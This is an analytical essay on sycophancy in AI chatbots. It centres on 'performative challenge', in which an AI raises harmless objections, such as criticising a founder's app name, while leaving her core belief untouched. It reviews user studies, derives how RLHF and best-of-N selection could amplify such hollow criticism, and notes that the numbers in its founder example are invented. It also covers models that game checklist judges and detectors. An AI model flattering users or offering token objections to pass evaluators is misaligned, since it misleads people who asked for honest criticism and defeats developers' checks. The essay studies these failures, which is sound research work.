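The product's name and launch date are in the founder's protective belt. If the AI criticises the name, she can change it and decide that the old one explains why only 3 of the 40 users subscribed. If the next trial goes badly, she can blame the August launch date. Each correction gives her another way to explain poor results without questioning her belief that customers will pay.

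The same corrections could eventually cast doubt on her core belief if she tested them. If the name was the problem, a trial under the new name should get about 12 subscribers out of 40. If it gets four, she can no longer blame the name, and after a few such failures there is little left to blame except low demand. Small challenges, unlike a list of unrelated faults, can also cast doubt on the core belief when they concern a reason *for* it, as the question about people who loved the app does, and the critic points out the connection.

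Experiments give little reason to expect that changing one belief or attitude will change related ones. Coppock and Green (2022) found that changing one political attitude need not change related ones, even in people whose attitudes fit together well. *When Information Affects Attitudes* (2025) used a language model to elicit an attitude that each person held deeply and the belief the person described as central to it. Each person then read a factual argument against that belief, a factual argument against another relevant belief they hadn't mentioned, or a placebo. Both arguments weakened the belief they addressed, and the effect lasted at least a week. But the argument against the central belief changed the attitude itself more, and for longer, so a rebuttal can weaken a belief and still leave the attitude mostly unchanged.

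### Moral commitments

A trial result counts against the founder's belief, but many moral beliefs can't be tested by experiment. Suppose a man believes that a doctor must never help a patient to die, and he asks an AI to challenge him. A real challenge has to give him the strongest reasons on the other side.

One such reason is that doctors already switch off ventilators when patients ask, knowing the patients will die. If that is permissible, the man needs to explain why it is so much worse to help a patient in agony who asks for a lethal drug. If he held the opposite view, the AI should instead ask about ill people who feel they are a burden and might come to feel they need an excuse for staying alive. In either case, correcting him on the date of a Dutch law would not challenge his commitment.

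Moral views usually rest partly on facts, and the AI should check those. He may believe, for instance, that legalisation leads families to put pressure on disabled relatives. But factual claims can also shield a principle from challenge. An AI could correct his statistics at length without touching a principle he would hold whatever they showed. To find out whether the figures are core to his view, it could ask whether different ones would change his mind. If he says no, they are peripheral, however much of his argument they take up.

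People who favour assisted dying could judge whether the AI had put their case as well as they would, since there is no answer key for the strongest opposing reasons. A tester could also compare the AI's version with the case it makes when asked neutrally. Whether the user changed his mind would be a poor measure of success, because he might hear the best arguments against his view and have good replies.

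Moral commitments aren't always core. In one of Cassario and Brandt's samples, the values of equality, liberty and tradition were no more central on average than positions on particular issues. But attitudes that people regard as moral tend to be hard to change. Luttrell and Togans (2021) describe earlier studies in which such attitudes held up better against group pressure and persuasive arguments.

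An AI can offer a real challenge without pretending that every moral question is balanced. If someone asks it to challenge their belief that slavery is wrong, it should tell them that even the strongest opposing reasons are poor. It could then ask what the belief requires of them when they buy clothes or phones that may have been made partly with forced labour, which they may find much harder to answer.

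## What people reward when they ask for criticism

If the founder scored every answer, she would score a performative challenge higher than plain praise only if she liked an answer more for seeming tough. She would score it higher than a real challenge only if an answer lost more points for contesting her belief that customers will pay than it gained for giving a useful warning. Psychologists know a fair amount about how people score chatbots that disagree with them, but rather less about how they score chatbots that only sound critical.

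### What disagreement costs

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 participants imagined being the poster in a dispute from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either took the poster's side or disapproved. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot either endorsed what they had done or disapproved.

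The table gives the estimated effect of affirming people instead of disapproving, in points on seven-point scales.

| What participants rated | Imagined disputes (two experiments) | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64, +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47, +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61, +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of coming back | +0.83, +0.96 | +0.61 |
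| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07, +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34, −1.04 | −0.49 |

The advice that people rated higher also left them less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those the AI had disapproved of apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had affirmed.

Ratings also depended on more than the advice itself. In the second experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the quality of the same reply 0.64 points higher when told a person had written it, but the label had no detectable effect on how much the reply persuaded them.

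It is harder to say how much of the penalty for disapproval was unfair. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gives some reason to think the disapproving reply was right, but participants had no personal stake. They did have one in the real conflicts, but there was no verdict to compare with the chatbot's disapproval. The chatbot had heard only the participant's side, and presumably some participants had behaved perfectly well and were entitled to rate it lower.

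The experiments also had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read a neutral reply as quiet approval. So a gap of half a point could mean that people enjoy affirmation, resent disapproval, or both. The distinction matters here because a performative challenge gives up some of the affirmation and avoids only the resentment.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a three-way choice that helps to separate the two. People talked briefly about a personal situation with each of three chatbots, which they knew only as A, B and C, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. The neutral chatbot set out several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one pointed out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning. All three ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone.

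The other 227 of the 500 choices went to the neutral and challenging chatbots. The study's chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the counts depart from an even three-way split, was 103.35. That fits a split of 125 and 102, but it doesn't show which chatbot got which count. Either way, the challenging chatbot got at least a fifth of the choices, and its count was within 23 of the neutral one's. People seem to have been drawn to affirmation more than they were put off by challenge.

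People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

The same researchers assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot used it in 12 sessions over three weeks to discuss personal problems involving questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found it more helpful than people with the challenging one found theirs, and the gap showed no sign of narrowing. Three weeks may be too short for people to warm to a critic, though, and the chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations.

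What people reward may also depend on what they are asked. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026), a Korean blog post written with the help of AI, describes an experiment that Hall and Hart published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. Each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a validating chatbot, a challenging chatbot, or a popular model with its ordinary settings. People liked the validating chatbot and enjoyed the conversation more, and were keener to use it again. But people who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart took as a sign that they were thinking harder.

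If Hall and Hart had been collecting ratings to train a model, "How much did you enjoy this?" and "How much did you learn?" would have favoured different chatbots. A developer could therefore train a franker model on ratings from the same people by changing the question. The model might not offer more real challenge, because feeling that you learned something is also an impression. The founder, for example, could feel that she had learned a lot about fonts. Lee points out that the experiment didn't test whether anyone made better decisions. It also covered only one conversation on one kind of problem, and Lee reports the direction of each difference but not its size.

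The ordinary chatbot had about the same effects as the validating one. That fits a finding by Cheng and colleagues, who tested 11 models on disputes in which the forum had condemned the person asking. On average, the models endorsed the person's conduct in 51% of these disputes.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments in which people discussed political issues such as gun control with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. In the third, some chatbots supplied facts and others only validated or disagreed. Rathje and colleagues, who ran the experiments, concluded that people's enjoyment came mainly from validation, while one-sided facts did more to shift their attitudes. If so, an evaluator's enjoyment is weak evidence that an AI has made a good case, for or against them.

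### What sounding critical earns

The evidence so far suggests that an AI could usually win approval by simply affirming people. A performative challenge can win approval only if people also reward the appearance of independence.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested something close to this. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that gave a neutral overview and then asked for their opinion. Half the chatbots then shifted to the participant's side, stressing only the benefits when talking to supporters and only the risks when talking to sceptics. The other half kept presenting both sides. Within each half, some chatbots were complimentary and others were plain and professional. Participants rated how artificial, insincere or eager to please the chatbot seemed, and Sun and Wang reversed these ratings to get an authenticity score from 1 to 7.

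| Manner | Shifted to the participant's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |
| Critical | Not tested | Not tested |

When the chatbot adopted a participant's opinion, it seemed less authentic if it also complimented them, but more authentic if it didn't. Trust followed the same pattern. People apparently grew suspicious of praise and agreement together, but took agreement alone as sincere.

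The effect is small, accounting for about 2% of the variation in authenticity. Each gap in the table is less than twice its standard error, so the finding depends on the two gaps being in opposite directions (p = 0.033). The two manners also came across as similar, with the complimentary chatbots scoring 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. Few people are likely to hold core beliefs about self-driving cars, which Sun and Wang chose because opinion was evenly divided. The average conversation also lasted under six minutes.

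Cheng and colleagues found a hint of the same thing. In one experiment, affirmation raised trust in the adviser's integrity less when the reply sounded warm and human than when it sounded flat. That difference barely reached statistical significance, and warmth made no difference to most of their other results.

The bottom row of the table, where a performative challenge would go, is empty. Sun and Wang deliberately left out negative manners such as hostility, partly because they saw them as contrary to sycophancy and partly because commercial chatbots avoid them. The "I'd push back on that" that the founder would get isn't quite hostile, but it wasn't tested either. If removing compliments makes agreement seem more sincere, adding a few objections might do so even more, or it might irritate people enough to cancel the benefit. Even chatbots that only kept presenting both sides annoyed participants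 more, and led them to look for flaws more, than chatbots that came to agree with them. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) mentions other manners and more divisive subjects as possible next steps.

People are also poor at noticing when an adviser hasn't exercised any judgement. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated the affirming and disapproving AIs as equally objective. The affirming replies rarely told people outright that they were right, and often used detached, academic language. One user asked whether they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. "Unconventional" sounds faintly critical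 but doesn't imply that the user should change anything.

In the political experiments, by contrast, people regarded the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as biased. Perhaps people expect those who disagree with them to be biased about politics, but not when giving relationship advice. They didn't see agreement as a reason for suspicion in either case.

However, a model's critical phrases aren't always empty. Stanford University reports that telling a model to begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. A critical phrase may therefore lead to some substantive criticism, because the model has to continue the sentence it has started. How substantive the criticism is, and what it targets, would depend on the model's training.

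### Critics who come round

The oldest relevant experiment dates from 1965. The psychologists Elliot Aronson and Darwyn Linder had 80 women at the University of Minnesota hold a series of short conversations with another woman, who was secretly working for the experimenters. After each conversation, the participant overheard the woman's opinion of her. Some participants heard only praise, some heard only criticism, and others heard the opinion change partway through the series. They later rated how much they liked the woman, from −10 to +10.

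Women who heard criticism turn into praise rated their evaluator 7.67 on average, compared with 6.42 among women who heard praise throughout, even though the first group heard fewer nice things. She averaged 2.52 when she only criticised and 0.87 when her praise turned into criticism, but the difference between these two wasn't statistically reliable. Aronson and Linder suggested several reasons why she was liked more when she moved from criticism to praise. The early criticism may have caused anxiety that the later praise relieved, and a person who has shown that she can criticise may seem more discerning when she approves.

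Only some later experiments have reproduced the 1.25-point advantage, so it would be unwise to conclude much from it. The discernment explanation is still worth taking seriously because it would apply to a chatbot. If people like a converted critic more than a constant supporter, they could rate an AI that raises the trial result and then concedes to the founder's weak reply above one that praised the plan from the start. But the women in Minnesota heard judgements of themselves, not of a plan, and did nothing to change them. The founder would also have the satisfaction of winning an argument, which could make the effect larger.

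Stern and Westphal's 2010 study of executives, *Stealthy Footsteps to the Boardroom*, suggests that manufactured resistance can be rewarded outside the laboratory. Arguing before conforming is one of several tactics it lists that disguise approval as something less welcome. A manager might also introduce a compliment by saying that it will embarrass the boss, or ask for advice about how the boss achieved such a success. The complimentary chatbot that also agreed didn't disguise its approval, which may be why it seemed less authentic.

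Stern and Westphal relied on surveys and records of appointments, so the tactics may not fully explain the board seats. Managers with backgrounds in politics, law or sales used the tactics more, and may be good at getting onto boards for other reasons. The study also can't show that the bosses would have punished sincere disagreement, though that seems likely.

### People who want frankness

Some users seem to reward frankness. TechRadar's *I find it sycophantic but it gives me dopamine hits* describes people who enjoy their chatbots' flattery, people who have set their chatbots to be more direct, and people who have stopped using AI because they can't stand the flattery. At least a fifth of people chose the challenging chatbot in the three-way comparison. Sharma and colleagues found that crowd-workers judging other people's misconceptions usually preferred a well-explained correction to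 a persuasive falsehood.

Willems describes from experience how a correction can raise trust. In a conversation on an unfamiliar subject, a model accepted every premise, and Willems trusted it less with each turn. Willems felt relieved when it finally rejected a claim. The rejection didn't prove that the rest of the conversation was right, but it showed that the model could disagree, and Willems argues that a model's agreement is informative only if it could credibly have disagreed.

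This is a good reason to value a critic, and it suggests that plain flattery would fare badly. It is less clear that performative challenge would. Willems had little confidence in the premises, so losing one of them was probably easy to accept. The example shows that correcting a loosely held belief can make a model seem more trustworthy about everything else.

That trust is deserved only if the adviser is more likely to challenge a false belief than a sound one. Suppose an honest adviser leaves the founder's belief about payment alone 90% of the time if it is sound and 20% of the time if it is false. The adviser's silence is then 4.5 times as likely if she is right. If she initially put her chance of being right at 50%, the silence should raise it to about 82%. A performative challenger would leave the belief alone in either case, so its silence should not change her estimate.

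This calculation depends on how often the AI would object to her belief about payment if that belief were false, not on how often it objects to her fonts. She can't learn that from one conversation, but she does see the objections to her fonts. If she takes them as a sign that she is dealing with the honest adviser, she will move from 50% to 82% on no evidence. Someone who never expected frankness from a chatbot would be less likely to make this mistake.

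People who like frankness may reward either kind of challenge, depending on whether they check what an objection is about. Lee recommends asking a chatbot for the strongest counterargument before making a decision, and warns that it is easy to accept a token objection and move on. Lee also suggests listing the options without revealing which one you prefer. That would make it harder for a chatbot to avoid challenging a belief, though the founder could hardly hide her hope that people will buy her app.

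### The missing comparison

No study seems to have compared objections to a core belief with objections to a peripheral one made in the same tone, so the penalty for disagreement is hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues had an AI contest people's view of their own conduct, which is often a core belief, but they didn't test replies that accepted the conduct and criticised a detail, such as the wording of a text message. Such replies might have scored as badly as open disapproval, or better than open praise.

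The three-way comparison held the tone instructions fixed, but its challenging chatbot could question anything. Some people who chose it may have liked hearing hard truths about their situation, and others may have liked a few objections they could easily answer. Both would count as a preference for challenge, so a developer who trained a model on those choices would reward both without knowing in what proportion.

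*Central attitudes in political belief systems are more resistant to change* found that people think less of arguments against a central attitude. This is the closest evidence on how approval depends on which belief is criticized. It suggests that people approve less of an objection the closer it gets to their core beliefs, but the study had no adviser whom participants might have appreciated for being honest.

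None of the chatbot experiments selected participants who had asked for criticism, and people who ask may behave differently from those who don't. They may be more willing to reward an objection that hurts, because they have at least accepted that they might hear one. The human preference data on openness are consistent with this. But someone who has asked for brutal honesty may also find it awkward to complain about an answer that looks brutal, and easy to enjoy one that leaves their plan intact.

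## How training on approval can select for harmless objections

People may rate an AI slightly higher for sounding tough and slightly lower for contradicting a core belief. Training can turn small differences in scores, if they are consistent, into large differences in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has this effect on an AI's tendency to agree with a user's mistake. The paper's mathematics covers any behaviour, so it can also be applied to harmless objections.

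### How training changes the mix of answers

If you ask a language model the same question many times, you get a mix of answers. Approval training makes highly rewarded answers more common, but developers usually also penalise the model for drifting too far from its original mix. Shapira and colleagues study the best possible compromise between these aims. For any one question, it is

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(β·r(y)) ÷ Z

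where π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before approval training, π(y) is its probability afterwards, and r(y) is its reward. β is the optimisation pressure. At β = 0 nothing changes, and higher values favour reward over staying close to the original mix. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one. If two answers start out equally likely and one earns a point more, it becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 1 and about 55 times as likely at β = 4.

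From this, Shapira and colleagues derive an exact result for any behaviour g, such as agreeing with a false belief:

change in g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) ÷ Z

The covariance, taken over the original model's answers, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So a behaviour spreads if the answers that show it have a higher average weight, e^(βr), than the answers that don't. When pressure is weak, the result simplifies to

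change in g ≈ β × Cov(g, r)

and only average rewards matter. Under strong pressure, the weights grow so steeply that a few exceptional answers can decide the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, every agreeing answer earns a modest reward, most corrections earn nothing and a few corrections earn a great deal. Weak pressure makes agreement more common, but strong pressure almost eliminates it.

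If the reward model fits raters' choices perfectly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections when raters prefer them on average, measured in log-odds. Log-odds give a lot of weight to overwhelming preferences, so agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still get a lower average reward if raters overwhelmingly prefer the correction in a few. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. If they are right, training an AI on the founder's ratings of advice about her own plan would make it more reluctant to disagree than training it on a stranger's ratings of the same advice.

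Researchers tested whether rewards predict behaviour. They took quiz questions, such as whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and added either a user's mistaken guess or a challenge to a previous answer. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the supportive answers scored higher on average.

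Shapira and colleagues then had a different language model answer the questions, using best-of-N selection. As N rose, the selected answer agreed with the user's mistake more often on questions where supportive answers had scored higher, and less often on the rest. The scores had predicted the direction of the change, although the reward models may partly have been rewarding an encouraging style, since the two sets of answers were written under different instructions. On most questions, stronger selection led to more correction, which may help explain why Sharma and colleagues got such mixed results when they optimised models for approval.

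The effect of a small incentive can also grow during training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues rewarded values such as social harmony or their opposites, the gap in inappropriate agreement grew from 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps to 2.95 after 1,000. Like a higher β, more steps move the model further towards what its judge rewards, though the two aren't quite the same.

### Three answers to the founder

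The following example applies the formula to performative challenge. It is not from Shapira and colleagues, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose that before approval training, the founder's AI praises her plan in 60% of its answers, criticizes the app's name in 10%, and points out in the other 30% that 3 in 40 people subscribed. She gives an answer one point if it makes her feel challenged and subtracts 0.6 if it contradicts a core belief. Praise therefore scores 0, criticizing the name (performative challenge) scores 1, and raising the subscription figure (real challenge) scores 0.4.

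| Optimisation pressure (β) | Agreement | Performative challenge | Real challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| 1 | 45.5% | 20.6% | 33.9% |
| 2 | 29.9% | 36.8% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 8.0% | 72.4% | 19.7% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 97.4% | 2.4% |

Real challenge becomes more common at first because it competes mainly with agreement, which earns less approval. A type of answer becomes more common as long as it earns more than the current average. The average starts at 0.22 but rises as performative challenges replace agreement. When β is about 1.4, the average passes the 0.4 that real challenge earns, so real challenge peaks at 34.3% and then declines.

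A developer who checked the AI at β = 1 would find that it agreed less, objected more and raised the trial result slightly more often, so they would naturally keep raising β. The weak-pressure formula is misleading in the same way. It predicts that real challenge will rise by 5.4 percentage points per unit of β, reaching 51.6% at β = 4, but the true figure is 19.7%.

Best-of-N selection gives the same rise and fall. A real challenge wins if the N drafts include at least one real challenge and no performative ones. With 4 drafts, it wins 53% of the time. With 16, it wins only 18.5% of the time, because there is an 81% chance that at least one draft is a performative challenge. With 32, it wins 3.4% of the time.

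Suppose the founder had no wish to be challenged. Agreement and harmless objections would both earn 0, and raising the trial result would earn −0.6. Real challenge would fall as soon as any pressure was applied, to 3.7% at β = 4 and 0.35% at β = 8. The founder who wants to be challenged hears about the trial more often than this at any positive pressure, and roughly five to seven times as often at these two.

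But her wish adds the same amount to both real and performative challenges, so it doesn't change the ratio between them. Real challenges start out three times as common, and each extra unit of β multiplies that ratio by about 0.55. The wish only moves probability from agreement to the two kinds of challenge, divided in their current ratio. As β grows, almost all of that probability goes to performative challenge.

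Real challenge survives strong pressure only if contradicting a core belief gains at least as many points as it loses. If the founder gave an extra 0.7 points for a warning about something that could sink her company, real challenge would score 1.1, and its share at β = 8 would be 87%. If she gave an extra 0.6, the two kinds of challenge would tie, and real challenge would approach 75%, keeping the original three-to-one ratio.

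### What could break the example

The example makes several assumptions, and some of them may be too pessimistic.

- She rates the answer before she learns how the business did. If she rated it a year after the launch, she would presumably mark down an AI that had spent its criticism on the name. Real challenge would win once a performative challenge earned less than 0.4.
- Both kinds of challenge earn the same point for feeling like a challenge. An objection to the belief about payment might feel tougher and more impressive, though it would have to earn 0.6 more to make up for the cost.
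- Everyone minds contradiction equally. Suppose instead that half of all founders take off 1.3 points for it and the other half add 0.1, so that the average cost is still 0.6. If the AI can tell them apart, at β = 4 it gives real challenges to the second group 80% of the time and to the first group 1.5% of the time. The average of about 41% is twice the figure in the table, but almost all the real challenges go to people who don't mind them.
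- Approval is the only reward. A separate reward of more than 0.6 for noticing the trial result would make real challenge win. It's easier to set one up for a number in a plan than for a moral conviction.
- Performative challenges are fairly common to begin with. If they made up 1% of answers, and agreement 69%, they would still reach 79% at β = 8. But training can't increase a kind of answer that the model never gives, so the earlier stages matter. Yang and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning exposed their three open models to between 7 and 43 times as many examples as preference training did. If those examples contain hollow criticism, the model will start with more of it.
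- Training reaches the best compromise separately for every question. In practice, what a model learns from one question affects its answers to others. People rating advice about strangers' plans might reward hard truths, and the habit could carry over to the founder's plan. So could a habit of hollow objections.
- Every answer fits one of the three types. A tactful AI might raise the trial result in a way that costs less than 0.6. Or it might raise the result and then back down, which could earn the full point while leaving her belief alone.

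The table shows how the mix changes as pressure grows. Nobody knows what value of β matches the training of a commercial chatbot, so we can't tell where today's models fall in the table.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues suggest correcting the reward directly. Whenever a user holds a false belief, the developer would replace the reward r with

r − λA

where A is 1 if a detector finds that the answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty λ should be just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common than it was before:

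λ = max(0, ln(m₁ ÷ m₀) ÷ β)

Here m₁ is the average weight, e^(βr), of the original model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average for its other answers. They prove that their way of meeting this requirement changes the trained model least. They haven't tried it on a real model, but they cite an experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

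If the detector treats challenge signals as disagreement, the AI can avoid the penalty by writing "I'd push back on that" and criticizing the app's name. Only open agreement counts against it, and training already reduces open agreement from 60% to 8% at β = 4. The formula therefore gives a penalty of zero, even though 72.4% of answers are performative challenges.

The developer could set a larger penalty by hand, but subtracting λ from agreement has the same effect on the mix of answers as adding λ to both kinds of challenge. The penalty therefore works like an artificial wish to be challenged and has the same weakness. For an evaluator without that wish, at β = 4 and with no penalty, the AI agrees 82.5% of the time, raises only harmless objections 13.8% of the time, and makes a real challenge 3.7% of the time. The formula sets λ at about 0.29, which brings agreement back down to 60% and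 raises harmless objections to 31.4% and real challenges to 8.6%. A developer who tracked only open agreement would conclude that sycophancy had fallen by more than a quarter, but most of the answers that replaced agreement would still avoid the core belief.

A better detector would count any answer that leaves the false belief alone. For the founder who wants to be challenged, this would keep the share of real challenges from falling below its original 30%. That share would rise only if the developer increased the penalty, and at β = 4 most of the remaining answers would still be performative challenges.

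Such a detector would be hard to build. Shapira and colleagues point out that users often imply their beliefs without stating them, and that neutrality is difficult to tell from mild endorsement. They also warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

Existing detectors make errors of this kind. *ELEPHANT* (2025) measures social sycophancy, or protecting someone's self-image too much. Its scorers check whether a reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct advice or accepts the user's framing. *FIGS* (2026) found that the validation scorer flags any acknowledgement of feelings, even one that opens a correct and independent reply. Cold replies written to minimise all three scores passed, although most failed a separate check on whether they gave the user the validation that was due. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) found that judges sometimes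 marked a reply as validating the user when it had validated someone else in the story. If a change of tone is enough to pass a detector, a brusque remark about the name would probably pass too.

Training on checklists has produced a similar problem. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes AI judges that give "vacuous credit", awarding points for a requirement even though the answer doesn't supply the required information or action. If judges do this often enough, training can reinforce generic statements, such as "I'd push back on that", at the expense of specific ones. *MetaRubric* recommends giving credit only for what an answer covers and supports with evidence. In the founder's case, criticism might earn points only if it names the assumption with the most evidence against it and states that evidence.

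*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that a model trained on checklist scores covered more of the checklist but met fewer of the criteria that physicians had set. The loss was 28.1 points when scored by one AI judge, but only 8.2 when scored by a judge from the same family as the one used in training. Before training, 27.5% of all the physicians' criteria that could earn points passed with the more lenient judge but failed with the other. After training, the share was about 45%, so the model seems to have learned to write answers that convinced the kind of judge it was trained with. An AI trained to seem challenging could likewise learn to produce what its evaluators mistake for a challenge.

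### When one form falls and another rises

No experiment seems to have penalised open agreement and then counted harmless objections. The closest evidence comes from studies that measured several forms of sycophancy at once.

Yang and colleagues ran the *ELEPHANT* scorers on their three models before and after preference training. The table gives the change in percentage points on 2,000 posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

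| Model | Accepts the poster's framing | Validates the poster's feelings | Avoids direct advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | −17.2 | +13.6 | +18.1 |
| Tülu 3 | −1.5 | −4.5 | +15.7 |
| SmolLM3 | +1.0 | −9.7 | −3.9 |

OLMo 3 became more willing to question the poster's account, but it also gave more comfort and less direct advice. Someone might come away from such an exchange feeling that the AI had questioned them, without having been told to do anything differently. The other two models changed in different ways, and nobody had set out to penalise the acceptance of framing, so this isn't evidence that suppressing one form generally raises another. But an average can hide a shift like this. Yang and colleagues' summary score for OLMo 3 rose by 4 points, and of the three changes in the table, it includes only the one in validation. It takes accepted framing and indirect advice from other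 sets of prompts, on which both fell by less than two points. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns that a single score can also lead developers to rank remedies in the wrong order.

Instructions don't reliably solve the problem. *ELEPHANT* instructed GPT-4o to avoid each form of social sycophancy, and all the scores fell substantially, which suggests that reducing one form of sycophancy doesn't always increase another. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that indirect advice and accepted framing were hard to remove without making the answers worse. *SWAY* (2026) told models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence them, but this made little difference overall and increased sycophancy in some models.

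Other researchers use a method called steering, in which they find a pattern of internal activity that goes with a behaviour and strengthen or weaken it as the model writes. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found that steering agreement with false claims in a 30-billion-parameter model changed that behaviour by an average of 16.6 percentage points, but changed praise and agreement with true claims by an average of no more than about one point each. The experiment mostly increased behaviours rather than reducing them, but it suggests that a developer could remove agreement with false claims and leave the praise in place. An AI might then stop telling the founder that customers will pay, but still praise her courage in asking.

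Buchan (2026) got a less precise result in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* after steering an 8-billion-parameter model away from agreement and giving it opposing statements on the same topics. Agreement fell by 88.9% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, such as whether cats or dogs are better. But agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 14.3%.

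The difference may lie in the examples used for the steering. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* used examples that separated agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones, while Buchan compared agreement of all kinds with disagreement. If so, a developer who wants to reduce performative challenge needs examples that separate it from real challenge, because examples of agreeing and disagreeing would mix the two. Buchan's result also suggests that a general push to disagree has most effect where the model has no firm view and can easily disagree, as with cats and dogs or the name of an app.

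A model can also become too resistant. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, with a user tentatively suggesting the right answer, and found that training models to be sceptical of users could make them reject such corrections. Its own method, which trains the model's reasoning, did better, with models accepting 64.8% to 79.6% of the corrections. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) compared several remedies and found that making a model better at resisting unsupported pressure often made it less responsive to real evidence, even when training aimed to improve both. An AI trained never to back down might keep saying that nobody will pay, even after the founder showed that a bug had hidden the payment page from most of her trial users.

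## What tests of current models show and miss

The numbers in the founder's example are invented, so they show only what approval training could do to a chatbot. Nobody seems to have asked commercial models for a challenge and then checked whether they avoid the beliefs people are most attached to. Researchers have tested parts of this separately, measuring how models answer people who welcome disagreement, how much flattery an apparent challenge can contain, how often models leave doubtful assumptions unchallenged, and how much an answer depends on who is asking.

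### People who welcome disagreement

Most encouragingly, the 14 models Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested were much less likely to agree inappropriately when users seemed open to disagreement.

Claude wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each designed to get a model to endorse one doubtful claim. Closed users were defensive or treated the matter as settled, while open users invited criticism or presented the claim as an open question. A third group gave mixed signals, for example by asking a question that was really a request for reassurance. The table gives the rate of inappropriate agreement for six of the models and the average for all 14.

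| Model | Closed users | Mixed signals | Open users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.9% | 37.4% | 36.3% |
| Grok-4 | 65.9% | 38.2% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | 45.3% | 20.1% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.3% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Average of all 14 | 34.2% | 16.6% | 14.0% |

An answer that skipped over a false claim counted as inappropriate agreement, so a model that always diverted users open to criticism to something harmless would have done very badly. No model did that badly, and GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus contested nearly everything they should have. Models trained on approval can therefore sometimes contradict people who ask for criticism.

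But most of the improvement came between closed users and those who gave mixed signals. A clear invitation to criticise lowered the average by only another 2.6 points. The models seem to have responded much more to signs that a user would resent disagreement than to signs that a user wanted it. Someone who poses a claim as an open question is also probably less attached to it than someone who calls it settled, so part of the fall may reflect models correcting people who weren't very attached to their claims. We can't tell from these figures, because the closed and open users made different claims, and the closed users' claims may have been harder to refute.

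The study also doesn't record which of the contested claims were core and which the user could drop without regret. Some were clearly core. One invented student has built a college application essay around a statistic linking housing policy to students' mental health. The essay is due in three days and wouldn't work without the statistic.

The label closest to attachment is stakes, meaning how much harm would follow if the model endorsed a false claim. Average rates were similar for medium stakes (22.3%) and high stakes (20.9%). But stakes differ from attachment, since people can readily accept a correction about a potentially fatal drug dose and still defend a bad poem for years.

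The test also gave the models only one claim to contest. The 14.0% rate for open users doesn't separate answers that simply agreed from any that criticised something else and left the claim alone.

The evidence from human ratings is similarly mixed. In the three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, raters had a modest preference for agreeable answers and a smaller one for *inappropriately* agreeable answers. When only one answer in a pair agreed inappropriately, raters preferred it more often than the other, but the difference was only 2.3 percentage points of all comparisons in the Anthropic dataset, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment.

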